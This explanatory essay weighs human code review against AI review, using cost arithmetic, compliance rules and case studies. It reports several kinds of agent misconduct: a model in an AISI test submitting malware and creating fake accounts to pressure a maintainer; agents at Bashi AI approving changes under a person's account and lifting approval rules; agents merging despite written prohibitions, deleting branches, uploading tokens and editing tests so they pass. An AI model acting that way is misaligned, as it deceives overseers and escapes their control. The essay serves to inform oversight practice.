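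By the same arithmetic, about 83 people could read the riskiest 5% of those changes at Fagan's pace. The premise therefore holds for routine changes at companies with this much output, where nobody can read everything carefully, but not for risky changes if a company can identify them and gives reviewers time to read them. Identifying them is not easy, since 68% of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

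### When reading a change is worth the cost

Monperrus describes weighing costs against benefits as a calculation, but puts numbers only on the costs. He cites the Google study as showing that developers spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, but the three hours a week that Sadowski and colleagues reported would be about 8% of a 40-hour week. Microsoft's six hours would be 15%. Monperrus does not estimate how many faults people catch after an agent has reviewed the code, or what those faults would have cost.

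The expected benefit of a human review is the chance that the change still contains a fault, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, times the harm the fault would do. If a review takes 15 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour, it costs $25. If 1% of changes still contain a fault after automated checks, and a reviewer would catch 30% of those, it takes about 333 reviews to catch one fault, at a cost of about $8,300. Reviewing every change is then worthwhile only if an average fault would cost more than that.

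A misaligned label on the shop's packing slip costs far less than that. A bug that refunds customers twice could cost far more, especially if nobody notices for a week. A change to the payment code may also be more likely to contain a remaining fault, and if the chance is 5%, the break-even point falls to about $1,700. Better AI reviewers raise the break-even point. If they halve the share of faulty changes from 1% to 0.5%, a fault has to cost about $16,700 to justify human review. Monperrus expects human review to lose its value over time in this way.

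The numbers are invented, but they show why the third premise can hold for routine changes and fail for risky ones at the same company. They leave out the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer, which would make human review more expensive, and what people gain from review besides catching faults.

Automated review can be slow and inconsistent, and someone has to deal with its findings. Anthropic's reviews take about 20 minutes on average, and separate runs of one model can find different bugs, which is why GitHub pays for several. Monperrus, by contrast, calls automated review instantaneous and deterministic, meaning that it gives the same result every time. In LeadDev's survey, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This can take longer than the automated search. Pogorelec describes a study of networking software in which automated analysis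 produced 312 possible vulnerabilities in about 10 hours, and researchers needed about 80 more hours to confirm that 99 of them were real. Searching existing software for security holes is a different task from reviewing a small change, but in both cases people spend time checking false alarms.

CodeRabbit itself has adopted a compromise. Gill told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review, and that it tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If engineers release risky changes without asking for a review, their work goes to a human reviewer until their record improves. Tracking defects gives the company some of the data required for the formula. Most other companies would have to start collecting it, since only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production.

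## Understanding, responsibility and trust as reasons for human review

Comparing the effort of a review with the faults it catches leaves out other reasons for having one. Even if AI reviewers improved until people found nothing the software had missed, a team might still want people to read changes so that someone understands the system, is responsible for it, or notices when an agent does more than it should.

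### Knowing a system well enough to repair it

One argument for human review is that people still need to understand how the system works, because they step in when agents can't repair a failure and decide what agents should build next. Developers used to learn this mainly by writing code, and partly by reading their colleagues' code. Once agents write the code, reading it is the main way left to learn, so a team that stops reading will gradually lose its knowledge of the system.

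Suppose the online shop's payments start failing on its busiest evening, and an agent proposes clearing the queue of unpaid orders and restarting the payment service. A developer who knows that the queue holds the only copy of those orders will refuse, but one who has never looked at that part of the code has no reason to object.

A team at mabl, a software-testing company, discussed this risk after one of its first projects on a new agent framework. mabl's *The mental model you skip when an agent writes the code* (2026) describes a colleague's worry about shipping changes without forming a mental model, a working idea of how the parts fit together and why. When something later breaks, the code's owner has no such model to debug from.

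How much developers' knowledge of the system matters depends on how many failures agents can't repair. Suppose agents fix 95% of incidents in ten minutes each. For the other 5%, a developer who knows the system needs one hour and a developer who doesn't needs six. The average recovery time is then 12.5 minutes with the first developer and 27.5 minutes with the second. If agents could fix 99% of incidents, the averages would be 10.5 and 13.5 minutes. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how this argument for human review weakens as agents improve. Averages can also understate the harm from long outages, since one six-hour outage can do more damage than 36 ten-minute ones.

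### Whether anyone needs a complete mental model

The Claude Code team, by contrast, says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase and that nobody needs one, according to InfoQ. Developers can ask Claude about a particular part when they need to. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* says that employees used to ask who had made a change. Now they first work out what they need to know, such as what caused a fault or why the team made a decision, and ask Claude.

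One advantage of explanations on demand is that Claude can read the current code, while a developer who reviewed a file in spring may remember an outdated version. Even before agents arrived, no one at a large company knew the whole codebase. The team doesn't dismiss understanding, since Wang lists building shared context as one of the two jobs of code review.

Review may also have been a poor way to learn a system in the first place. Kent Beck, a programmer who has long written about software practice, recalls in his newsletter that reviewers were already skimming changes and approving them as a formality before AI sped everything up. mabl's account describes reviewers agreeing to changes they can't evaluate. Requiring people to approve more changes this way would teach them very little.

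But a developer who relies on explanations must know what to ask and recognize when an answer is wrong. In the payment failure, the developer would have to think to ask whether the orders exist anywhere else. If the agent has misunderstood the queue, its explanation may repeat the mistake. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, an anonymous commentary (claudenews, 2026), also points out that developers who usually get by without a complete mental model may still need one at times.

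Some evidence suggests that people learn less when AI helps with the code. tianpan.co (2026) reports an Anthropic study in which participants with AI assistance took as long as a control group but scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test. The largest drop was in debugging, the skill that matters most during an outage. The study compared people working with and without AI, so it does not show whether careful review of an agent's code would make up for the loss.

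sysid's *Our Mental Models Cannot Be Outsourced* quotes the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey on student teams that used AI assistants. By week seven or eight they were stuck, because nobody could explain why the team had made its design decisions. Students have less experience to fall back on than professionals. They were also missing the reasons for decisions, which reading the changed lines may not reveal.

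None of this evidence measures how long professional teams take to recover from failures. Intercom's downtime from faulty changes fell while agents wrote most of its code, so heavy use of agents doesn't have to make outages longer. But people there still approved most of the agents' changes. A company could use drills to test whether reviewing changes helps developers recover faster. It could break part of a copy of its system in a way that agents couldn't repair, then time the repairs by developers who had reviewed the changes to that part, read only summaries of them, or done neither.

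Even if the reviewers did much better, that wouldn't justify reading every change. A developer learns little about the shop from its tenth routine package update. Each part of the system needs at least one person who knows its design, its dangerous operations and the reasons behind them. That person could read the larger changes, before or after the merge, and skip most of the others.

### Separation of duties and the rules behind it

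The argument from responsibility is that somebody has to answer when software harms people. An agent can't pay damages or lose its job, so a person has to decide whether to accept a change, and the company has to be able to show who decided.

Many companies also require separation of duties, which means that nobody can complete every step of a sensitive process alone. A developer at the shop who could both write and release a change to the refund code could send refunds to a private account. If a colleague has to approve the change, the fraud succeeds only if that colleague is also dishonest or is careless. This protection is valuable even if the colleague never finds an ordinary bug.

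The rules differ in how much they require of a named person. Under the relevant criterion in SOC 2, the standard that Mirage follows, a company is expected to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. The criterion doesn't prescribe review by two people, according to *Who Approved This?*. Each company chooses its controls and shows the auditor evidence that it followed them. This allows Mirage's policy of accepting Claude's approval alone for low-risk files. The draft requirements of SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, are stricter and call for two trusted persons to agree on changes to protected branches, the versions of the code that a platform guards with extra rules.

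The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes a company's chief executive and chief financial officer, rather than its code reviewers, personally responsible for its financial reports. They must certify the reports, and management must assess the controls behind them. A faulty or dishonest change to accounting software could make the figures wrong, so auditors examine who can make and approve such changes. Meta's RADAR leaves the review of code covered by the Act to people, probably because executives would otherwise have to defend a language model's approval as an effective control.

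Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is more specific about reviewers. If a company manually reviews its custom software before release, someone other than the author must do the review and management must approve the result. None of these rules requires one accountable person to read every line of every change.

### The approvals at Bashi AI

Bashi AI, a London startup, builds software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. As evidence of control, it planned to show that someone other than the author had approved each change and that the required tests had passed before the merge.

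In *Who Approved This?*, Adam Manji, who leads the company's three-person engineering team, describes running many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One session assigned work and merged the results. Another reviewed the engineers' pull requests, checked that the tests had passed on the latest version, and submitted approvals. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own and worked through Manji's, so GitHub recorded these approvals as Manji's.

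From 3 October 2026, GitHub enforced both conditions on the main branch, the shared version of the code. By 16 October the team had merged 263 changes, not counting automatic package updates. Every change had passed the tests and had an approval from an account other than its author's. For 192 changes, that approval came from an engineer's account. For the other 71, or 27%, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and the session transcripts show that an agent submitted all 71 of those approvals.

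Of those 71 changes, 57 were also marked as involving an agent on the engineer's side. For each of these, the record showed one person checking another's work, even though agents had worked on the change and submitted the approval.

Manji made the decisions on some of the 71 changes and had an agent pass them on, but left other decisions to agents. Manji kept no record of which were which, and nobody can reconstruct it now. By 16 October, 43 of the changes had reached production, and Manji expects that an auditor would read their approvals as the technical lead's own.

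The engineers' approvals don't show that a person read all the code either. One engineer had agents read each change, run the tests and draft the review, then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. On a scale of 1 to 5, this engineer rated the statement "I've read and understood every changed line" 3, and the other rated it 4. Both said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One such check found a test that failed in three of five local runs although it had passed in CI.

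An approval can also lose its conditions when GitHub records it. One engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that a particular problem be fixed. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix.

Manji compares the questions an auditor might ask with what GitHub records:

| Auditor's question | What GitHub records | What remains unknown |
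|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The account, decision and time | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Was the approved version the one merged? | The version approved and the version merged | How well the approval covers a change combined from several others |
| Did the tests pass first? | The result and its timing | What the tests contained at that time |
| Did anything bypass the process? | The current protection settings | Past settings, and merges into unprotected branches |
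| Who merged it? | The account and time | Whether an agent acted, and on whose instruction |

The study covers one small company and only two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, and analysed the data with Claude's help. No auditor has yet judged the evidence. But the problem could arise wherever agents act through people's accounts, and a company that never checks its transcripts would see a perfect record of approvals.

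Anthropic's course material recommends settings that address part of the problem. Only counting approvals is not enough, because GitHub can count a bot's approval too, so Anthropic advises customers to require approval from code owners who are all people and to keep those people's credentials away from agents. Bashi AI failed to meet the last condition. Manji plans to give the agents their own accounts before the audit and to disclose the approvals they submitted.

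### Owning a decision without reading the code

A sceptic could reply that a signature only determines whom to blame. If a developer approves 30 changes a day without reading them, the company knows who approved each one but is no safer. It would also be unfair to hold that developer responsible for faults that nobody gave them time to find.

Osmani (2026) argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that agents can do much of the line-by-line reading. Open-source projects often take a similar position. In the count of AI policies that Rahman and colleagues cite, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, although most required human involvement.

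This kind of ownership is meaningful if the owner can find out what the change does, has time to ask questions, and can refuse it. The developer who fixes the shop's spreadsheet could accept responsibility after checking the test results and downloading a few orders. For a change to the refund code, the company might also require a check by a second person who had no part in the work.

Manji suggests that teams state what an approval means. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that a person had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. That may be a reasonable standard, as long as nobody presents it to clients as a line-by-line reading. Responsibility therefore requires an identifiable person with real power to refuse the change, and a truthful record of the decision. It requires a full reading only where the law, a contract or the company's own policy does.

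### Checking the agent as well as the code

People also review changes because they can't assume that an agent has stayed within its instructions. An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent, and text inside a change can mislead it. On this view, human review is a check on the whole automated process.

In an extreme case in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) reported in October that the model also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the model told the maintainer a warning was unfair. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

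According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic called the conduct towards the maintainer "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it acknowledged that its set-up had partly enabled the behaviour. The rate of 9 in 43 therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents would behave this way during ordinary programming.

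AISI's researchers then repeated the scenario in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. A team therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether its own change is harmless.

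*How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists more ordinary examples from Anthropic's internal log. Agents deleted branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these actions to overeagerness, meaning the agent tried to help but went further than the user intended.

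Reviewing code before a merge would not have prevented these actions, because the agents took them while they were still working. Asking a person to approve each action is a more direct check, but Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of such requests and that people stop paying close attention. Most requests are presumably harmless, so the high acceptance rate does not by itself show carelessness, but users have to spot any dangerous request among many that they should approve.

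Anthropic built auto mode to let software decide whether to allow a coding agent's actions. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through about nine of 52 real overreaching ones (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### Written rules and enforced permissions

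If people tire of approving an agent's actions and software misses some dangerous ones, it may be safer to remove the agent's ability to take dangerous actions. A small example is Whelk, a server with apps for phones and computers that Duncan Grazier works on alone. Of the repository's first 2,364 commits, 1,551 listed an AI model as co-author.

*Only the Human Merges* (Grazier, 2026) describes two rules that began as sentences in a file. One prohibited agents from writing comments in the code, but seven weeks later there were about 1,200 new ones. The other prohibited agents from merging. An agent broke it on 24 September, and four days later Grazier replaced the sentence with a permission on the server. From then until Grazier published the account on 17 November, no agent merged a change.

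Bashi AI had the same trouble with written instructions. On 19 August, an agent assigned to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but technical controls fully enforced only three of them. Another 35 were text that an agent might or might not follow.

A permission also fails if an agent can change it. Grazier's agents could not grant themselves the right to merge, but Bashi AI's agents worked through an administrator's account that could suspend the approval rule it had to follow. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change, and restored the requirement ten seconds later. During an emergency security repair over the next few days, agents' scripts repeatedly lifted the rule for one merge at a time. *Who Approved This?* describes these as deliberate exceptions, so the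 agents were not necessarily defying anyone.

The records were also sometimes wrong. On 1 October, the merge script recorded that four changes had passed their tests, but three had failed and the fourth had no test run before the merge. The script had read a general status instead of the result of the required test. Because the log could mislead people who trusted it, Manji checked every merge against GitHub's own records.

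Grazier still approves every change, so output is limited to what one person can read carefully in a day. Grazier considers this limit right for software that holds private data. The server permission guarantees that no change merges without Grazier's consent, but it doesn't require Grazier to read the change carefully.

Permissions can't replace all human review, because they restrict what an agent does and not what its code does after the merge. Once the shop merges a change to its payment service, that code can move customers' money. Reading a random sample of changes would help the shop notice a recurring problem but would rarely stop a single harmful change. Suppose a person reads 5% of changes and recognises half of the harmful ones among them. The chance of catching any particular harmful change is 2.5%. With 40 harmful changes, the chance of catching at least one is about 64%.

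Under the argument from trust, a person needs to read every change to code that could cause serious and lasting harm before the change merges. How much code that covers depends partly on the system's design. If only the payment service can move money, people need to read changes to that service and to the permissions around it. If every part of the program can move money, people need to read changes to all of it.

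## What people can review instead of the code

If people can't read every change carefully, they could review the specification and other material around the code and leave the code to software. Ankit Jain runs Aviator, which sells tools to teams that work with agents. In *How to Kill the Code Review*, Jain proposes that people review specifications, plans, constraints and acceptance criteria (the conditions a change must meet) before an agent writes anything. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) goes further and treats the code as disposable, because a team can regenerate it from the specification.

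Suppose the online shop's manager wants customers to get a refund if they return an item within 30 days. An agent implements the rule with two serious faults. The 30 days start on the wrong date, and some customers never receive their refund because a payment fails.

### The specification

The agent drafts a specification: "A customer who returns an item within 30 days of the order date must receive a full refund." The manager meant 30 days from delivery. Under the drafted rule, a customer whose sofa takes five weeks to arrive could never get the refund. The code will count from the order date, the tests will confirm that it does, and a reviewer who compares the code with the specification will find that they match. Only someone who reads the specification and knows what the shop wants can recognise the mistake. At this stage, correcting it only requires changing "order" to "delivery".

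Small differences in wording can matter. One developer quoted in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) said their team writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

People can't tell from reading a specification whether the code follows it. They may also not notice what the specification leaves out, such as what should happen if the payment provider rejects a refund.

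People also have to read the specification. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, 13 of whom used specification tools without having built one. Most of those 13 read specifications only partly or had other agents review them. People who read every specification in full typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. In 266 public repositories, bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on specifications. Comments don't show who read a specification without commenting, but a team that moves its review from code to specifications may end up skimming the specifications too. Practitioners also tended to skip specifications for small tasks and bug fixes, so many routine changes have no specification to review.

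Aviator's *I said code review was dead. Here’s what I got wrong* describes a trial of the approach. A team spent two days writing and reviewing a detailed specification, and an agent then wrote about 6,000 lines of code. A second agent took six minutes to check the code against 65 acceptance criteria and judged that it met 60, failed four and partly met one. Jain reports that reviewing the specification caught problems that would have required a full rework later. But the second agent could check only the criteria it was given, and Jain doesn't report how many faults appeared afterwards. The two days of work are also hard to reconcile with Jain's advice, in the same article, that a specification need be no more than an ordinary work ticket.

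### The plan

A plan or design document describes how the agent will build the change, including which parts of the program it will alter. For the refund rule, the agent plans to put the 30-day check in the shop's website. A developer who knows that staff handle telephone returns in a separate program will see that the old rule would still apply to those returns. The developer can have the agent put the check in the payment service, which both programs use.

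Someone who reads an agent's plans can prevent some of the duplication that makes code hard to maintain. But a plan doesn't show whether the agent followed it. Software can detect when a change touches files outside the plan, but not when the agent writes poor code in the right file. Plans also omit small decisions, such as what to do when a payment fails.

### The tests

Tests can be easier to review than code if they read like a list of examples. In a shop's refund tests, for example, a return after 29 days gets a refund and a return after 31 days doesn't. Someone reading the list might notice that none of the orders used a discount code, and ask whether the shop will refund the full price or the discounted one.

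A test can't reveal a fault in a situation it never creates. When the payment provider returns an error, the refund code logs it but still marks the order as refunded, even though the customer gets no money. The tests miss this because they replace the provider with a mock, a stand-in for a real component, and this mock accepts every refund. The mock sensibly keeps the tests from moving real money, but someone has to think of making it fail. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' commits to test files added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits to test files.

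Tests often miss error handling. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that half of 4,387 agent pull requests that changed program code included no test changes. When they ran the test suites for merged changes, the tests did not execute 81% of the new lines inside error-handling blocks in Python, or 86% in Java, although the Java sample had only 43 such lines.

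Even a test that runs the right code may check very little. A refund test could call the refund function and pass whatever amount is refunded, as long as the program doesn't crash. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) classed 80.2% of agents' changes to test files as having weak checks or none. That figure overstates the problem, because an edited file may already contain good checks outside the edited lines. Among new test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data ends in July 2025 and includes no human-written tests for comparison.

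A team can measure how strong its tests are by deliberately breaking the code and checking whether the tests fail. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) used this method, along with a list of situations the tests had to cover. The best agent met all the requirements in 44% of attempts, and even the strongest models missed edge cases.

### Tests by the agent that wrote the code

An agent might take "within 30 days" to mean fewer than 30 and write code that refuses a return on day 30. If the same agent then writes a test for day 30, it may well repeat the mistake and check for a refusal, so the incorrect code would pass.

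Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), using five language models and three sets of short Python tasks. They collected faulty programs that the models had written, then had the models write tests. The tests detected 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty program, and 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. Both kinds of test ran at least 95% of the program's lines on average, so a coverage report would not have revealed the difference.

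The study used mostly smaller models and faults chosen to be hard to detect, so both percentages may be lower than in ordinary work. The gap between them is more informative, and it supports writing tests from the specification before the code exists. Writing the tests in a new conversation doesn't guarantee that they are independent of the code, since the same model may misread "within 30 days" both times. It is safer for the manager to write the expected result for day 30.

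Holkeri (2026), in *Should humans still review all your code?*, suggests that when an agent writes a test after the code, it should temporarily remove its change and confirm that the new test fails. This catches tests that would pass whatever the code did, but it would not catch the day-30 mistake, because that test would also fail without the new code. Holkeri also describes how StrongDM keeps its test scenarios outside the codebase so that agents can't tailor their code to them.

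### Changes to existing tests

An existing test records an earlier decision about what the software should do. Suppose one of the shop's tests checks that the program refuses refunds on clearance items. The new rule makes this test fail, so the agent changes the expected result from "refused" to "refunded", and CI passes again. The edit is correct if the manager wanted the new rule to cover clearance items, but no one can tell that from the code or the test. If the manager didn't want that, the edit has removed the only automatic warning of the mistake.

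Agents may make such edits less often than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests within 391 Java repositories. Pull requests with agent involvement were more likely to add tests than human ones of similar size, but their odds of modifying existing tests were about a quarter to a third lower. They were also less likely to delete tests. When they did modify tests, they more often added checks. These counts don't show how often an edit weakened a test.

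A merge gate can require a person to review any pull request that edits or deletes an existing test. It can also run the old tests against the new code and list every failure, so the reviewer sees which earlier decisions the change would overturn. More elaborate rules may be less reliable. Salesforce's *Maintaining code quality at agent speed* reports that agents often satisfy the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent forbidden to use mocks may write a thin wrapper that does the same job.

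### Evidence that the change works

An agent can also supply a test report, a log or a recording of the software in use. For the refund rule, it runs a copy of the shop, returns an order and records the screen. The manager watches the recording and notices that the confirmation email still promises store credit. Nobody had mentioned the email in the specification or written a test for it.

The recording shows only one run, in which the payment went through, so the change looks finished. An experienced reviewer might ask for a second run with the payment provider disconnected, which would reveal the false refund record.

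Dautovi and Wu tried to measure how often pull requests contain evidence that matches what they change in *VeeReview* (October 2026). They paired 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories, made within 90 days of each other and as close in size as possible. They used a language model to classify whether each pull request contained the first three kinds of evidence in the table. For the fourth, they used a fixed rule based on whether new or existing test files appeared to match the changed code. Each percentage excludes pull requests to which that kind of evidence did not apply.

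| What the pull request involves | Matching evidence | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated requirement | Proof that the change meets it | 26.8% | 10.0% |
| Behaviour of the whole system | A test of the whole system | 33.0% | 15.0% |
| A connection between components | A test of the components together | 28.0% | 11.7% |
| The logic of one component | A test of that component | 57.7% | 51.6% |

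Dautovi and Wu predicted that agents would more often leave their work without a matching check. They found the opposite for all four kinds, although the difference for connections between components was not statistically significant.

The measurements are too unreliable to show that agents verify their work better than people. VeeReview had to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time, but on 25 test cases it agreed only 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of evidence. The two human raters also agreed with each other only weakly, so their labels were a poor standard. Agents linked their work to an issue more often than people did (29.7% against 11.6%), and the language model may have scored their work higher because of this tidier presentation. The difference in the fourth row, the only row that the wording of a pull request couldn't affect, disappeared after adjustment for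 issue links, test files and size.

### The written explanation

Thariq Shihipar told Willison that developers on the Claude Code team sometimes produce a separate document to explain a complex pull request to its reviewers. A good explanation gives the reasons for a change and can reveal work that nobody requested. The manager who reads the explanation of the refund rule learns that the agent also changed when gift vouchers expire, and can have that change removed without looking for it in the code.

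An explanation is weak evidence for its own claims. In this one, the claim that the code "handles errors from the payment provider" is true only in the sense that the program doesn't crash. Explanations can also be wrong. Dautovi and Wu checked 77 statements by their language model that a pull request had added no test, and in 21 cases the pull request contained a test file.

The shop could require the agent to link each claim to a test result and to list every choice the specification left open. If the list included "after a payment error, mark the order as refunded", the manager would object at once. But the agent might omit that choice, leaving the fault visible only in the code.

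### Finster's case for tests over reading

Finster argues in *Is Code Review Dead?* that a team that reads code to check its business logic should write better tests instead. Ordinary tools should enforce fixed rules such as formatting, because they are cheaper and more dependable than agents. Agents can review clarity and architecture, because judging these depends on recognising patterns. When code passes these checks, Finster now ships it without reading it.

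Tests have an advantage over reading the code because they repeat the same check after every later change. A reviewer who works out that the code accepts returns on day 30 has checked this only once.

In Finster's approach, described in *Automated Code Review with AI Agents Reference Architecture*, the team writes its business rules as test scenarios before any coding starts, and agents confirm that each scenario has a test with a meaningful check. The remaining errors should then come from scenarios nobody wrote down. The document warns teams without a solid delivery process not to start with this method, and says it doesn't replace human review.

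Critics reply that there are always scenarios nobody wrote down. One reader of Jain's essay commented that its supporters underestimate how hard it is to write a full specification compared with writing the code. A program has to do something when a payment fails, even if nobody has decided what. The agent then chooses a behavior, and often only the code records that choice. Shihipar similarly told Willison that a codebase may be the only copy of its own specification because nobody knows every branch.

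*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) reports a case where an agent had to make a component called CronTab work with Python 3. Its change passed the tests for that task and the next one, but the agent had fixed only the parts those tests exercised. In a later task, eight of ten tests failed because of the parts it hadn't fixed.

Finster would presumably class the failed refund as an error in the requirements, since nobody wrote a scenario for it, but the customer is still missing the money. A person reading the code would come to the error branch and have reason to ask what should happen there, though they might also skim past it. It makes sense to test every rule the team can state and to read code where an unstated decision could do serious harm. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, works similarly, relying on tests and other automatic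 constraints for some code and reading the rest.

Mathematical proof would not remove the need for judgement either. A team can write a precise statement about a program and have software check a proof that it holds for every possible input, which no set of tests can do. Someone still has to decide whether the statement describes what the shop wants. The shop might prove that a refund never exceeds the price the customer paid, but a program that never refunds anything would satisfy that statement. The shop might also prove that every return within 30 days of the order date earns a full refund, and the proof would be valid even though the order date is the wrong date to count from.

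### Random samples after the merge

A team that stops reading most changes can still estimate how many serious faults get through by having people carefully read a random sample of merged changes. Like Meta's deferred review, this happens too late to keep a fault out of the codebase, but it shows how well the tests and automated reviewers are working.

If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen merges and find no serious fault, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all merges have one. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of choosing 300 merges without a serious fault would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When reviewers find no serious faults, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of merges they read, so 3,000 clean merges would lower it to about 0.1%. If they find one serious fault among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

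The calculation is correct only if reviewers recognise every serious fault they read. If they recognise half, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below about 2%. The sample must also be random, because engineers who pick changes that look interesting, or skip the long ones, will get a misleading answer. A team should sample again after it changes its model or its merge rules, because the old result applies to a process it no longer uses.

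The number of changes people need to review hardly depends on how many a company merges. At 15 minutes each, 300 reviews take 75 hours, whether the company merges 3,000 changes a month or 30,000 a day. But if just under 1% of changes had serious faults, a company merging 3,000 a month would have about 30 serious faults a month, while one merging 30,000 a day would have nearly 300 a day. The larger company may therefore want to rule out a much lower fault rate, which requires a larger sample.

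Sampling works poorly for rare, severe faults. Suppose one merge in 10,000 lets a stranger send refunds to any bank account. A sample of 300 merges has a 3% chance of including such a change. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 merges without finding one, which would take 7,500 hours. At 1,000 merges a month, the shop would merge such a fault about every ten months.

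The shop needs protection that doesn't depend on people choosing the right change to review, because rollback alone wouldn't recover money that has already gone to a stranger. People can review every change to the payment service before it merges, and the shop can also make the service block refunds of more than the customer paid, send money only to the original card, and stop automatic refunds once they reach a daily limit.
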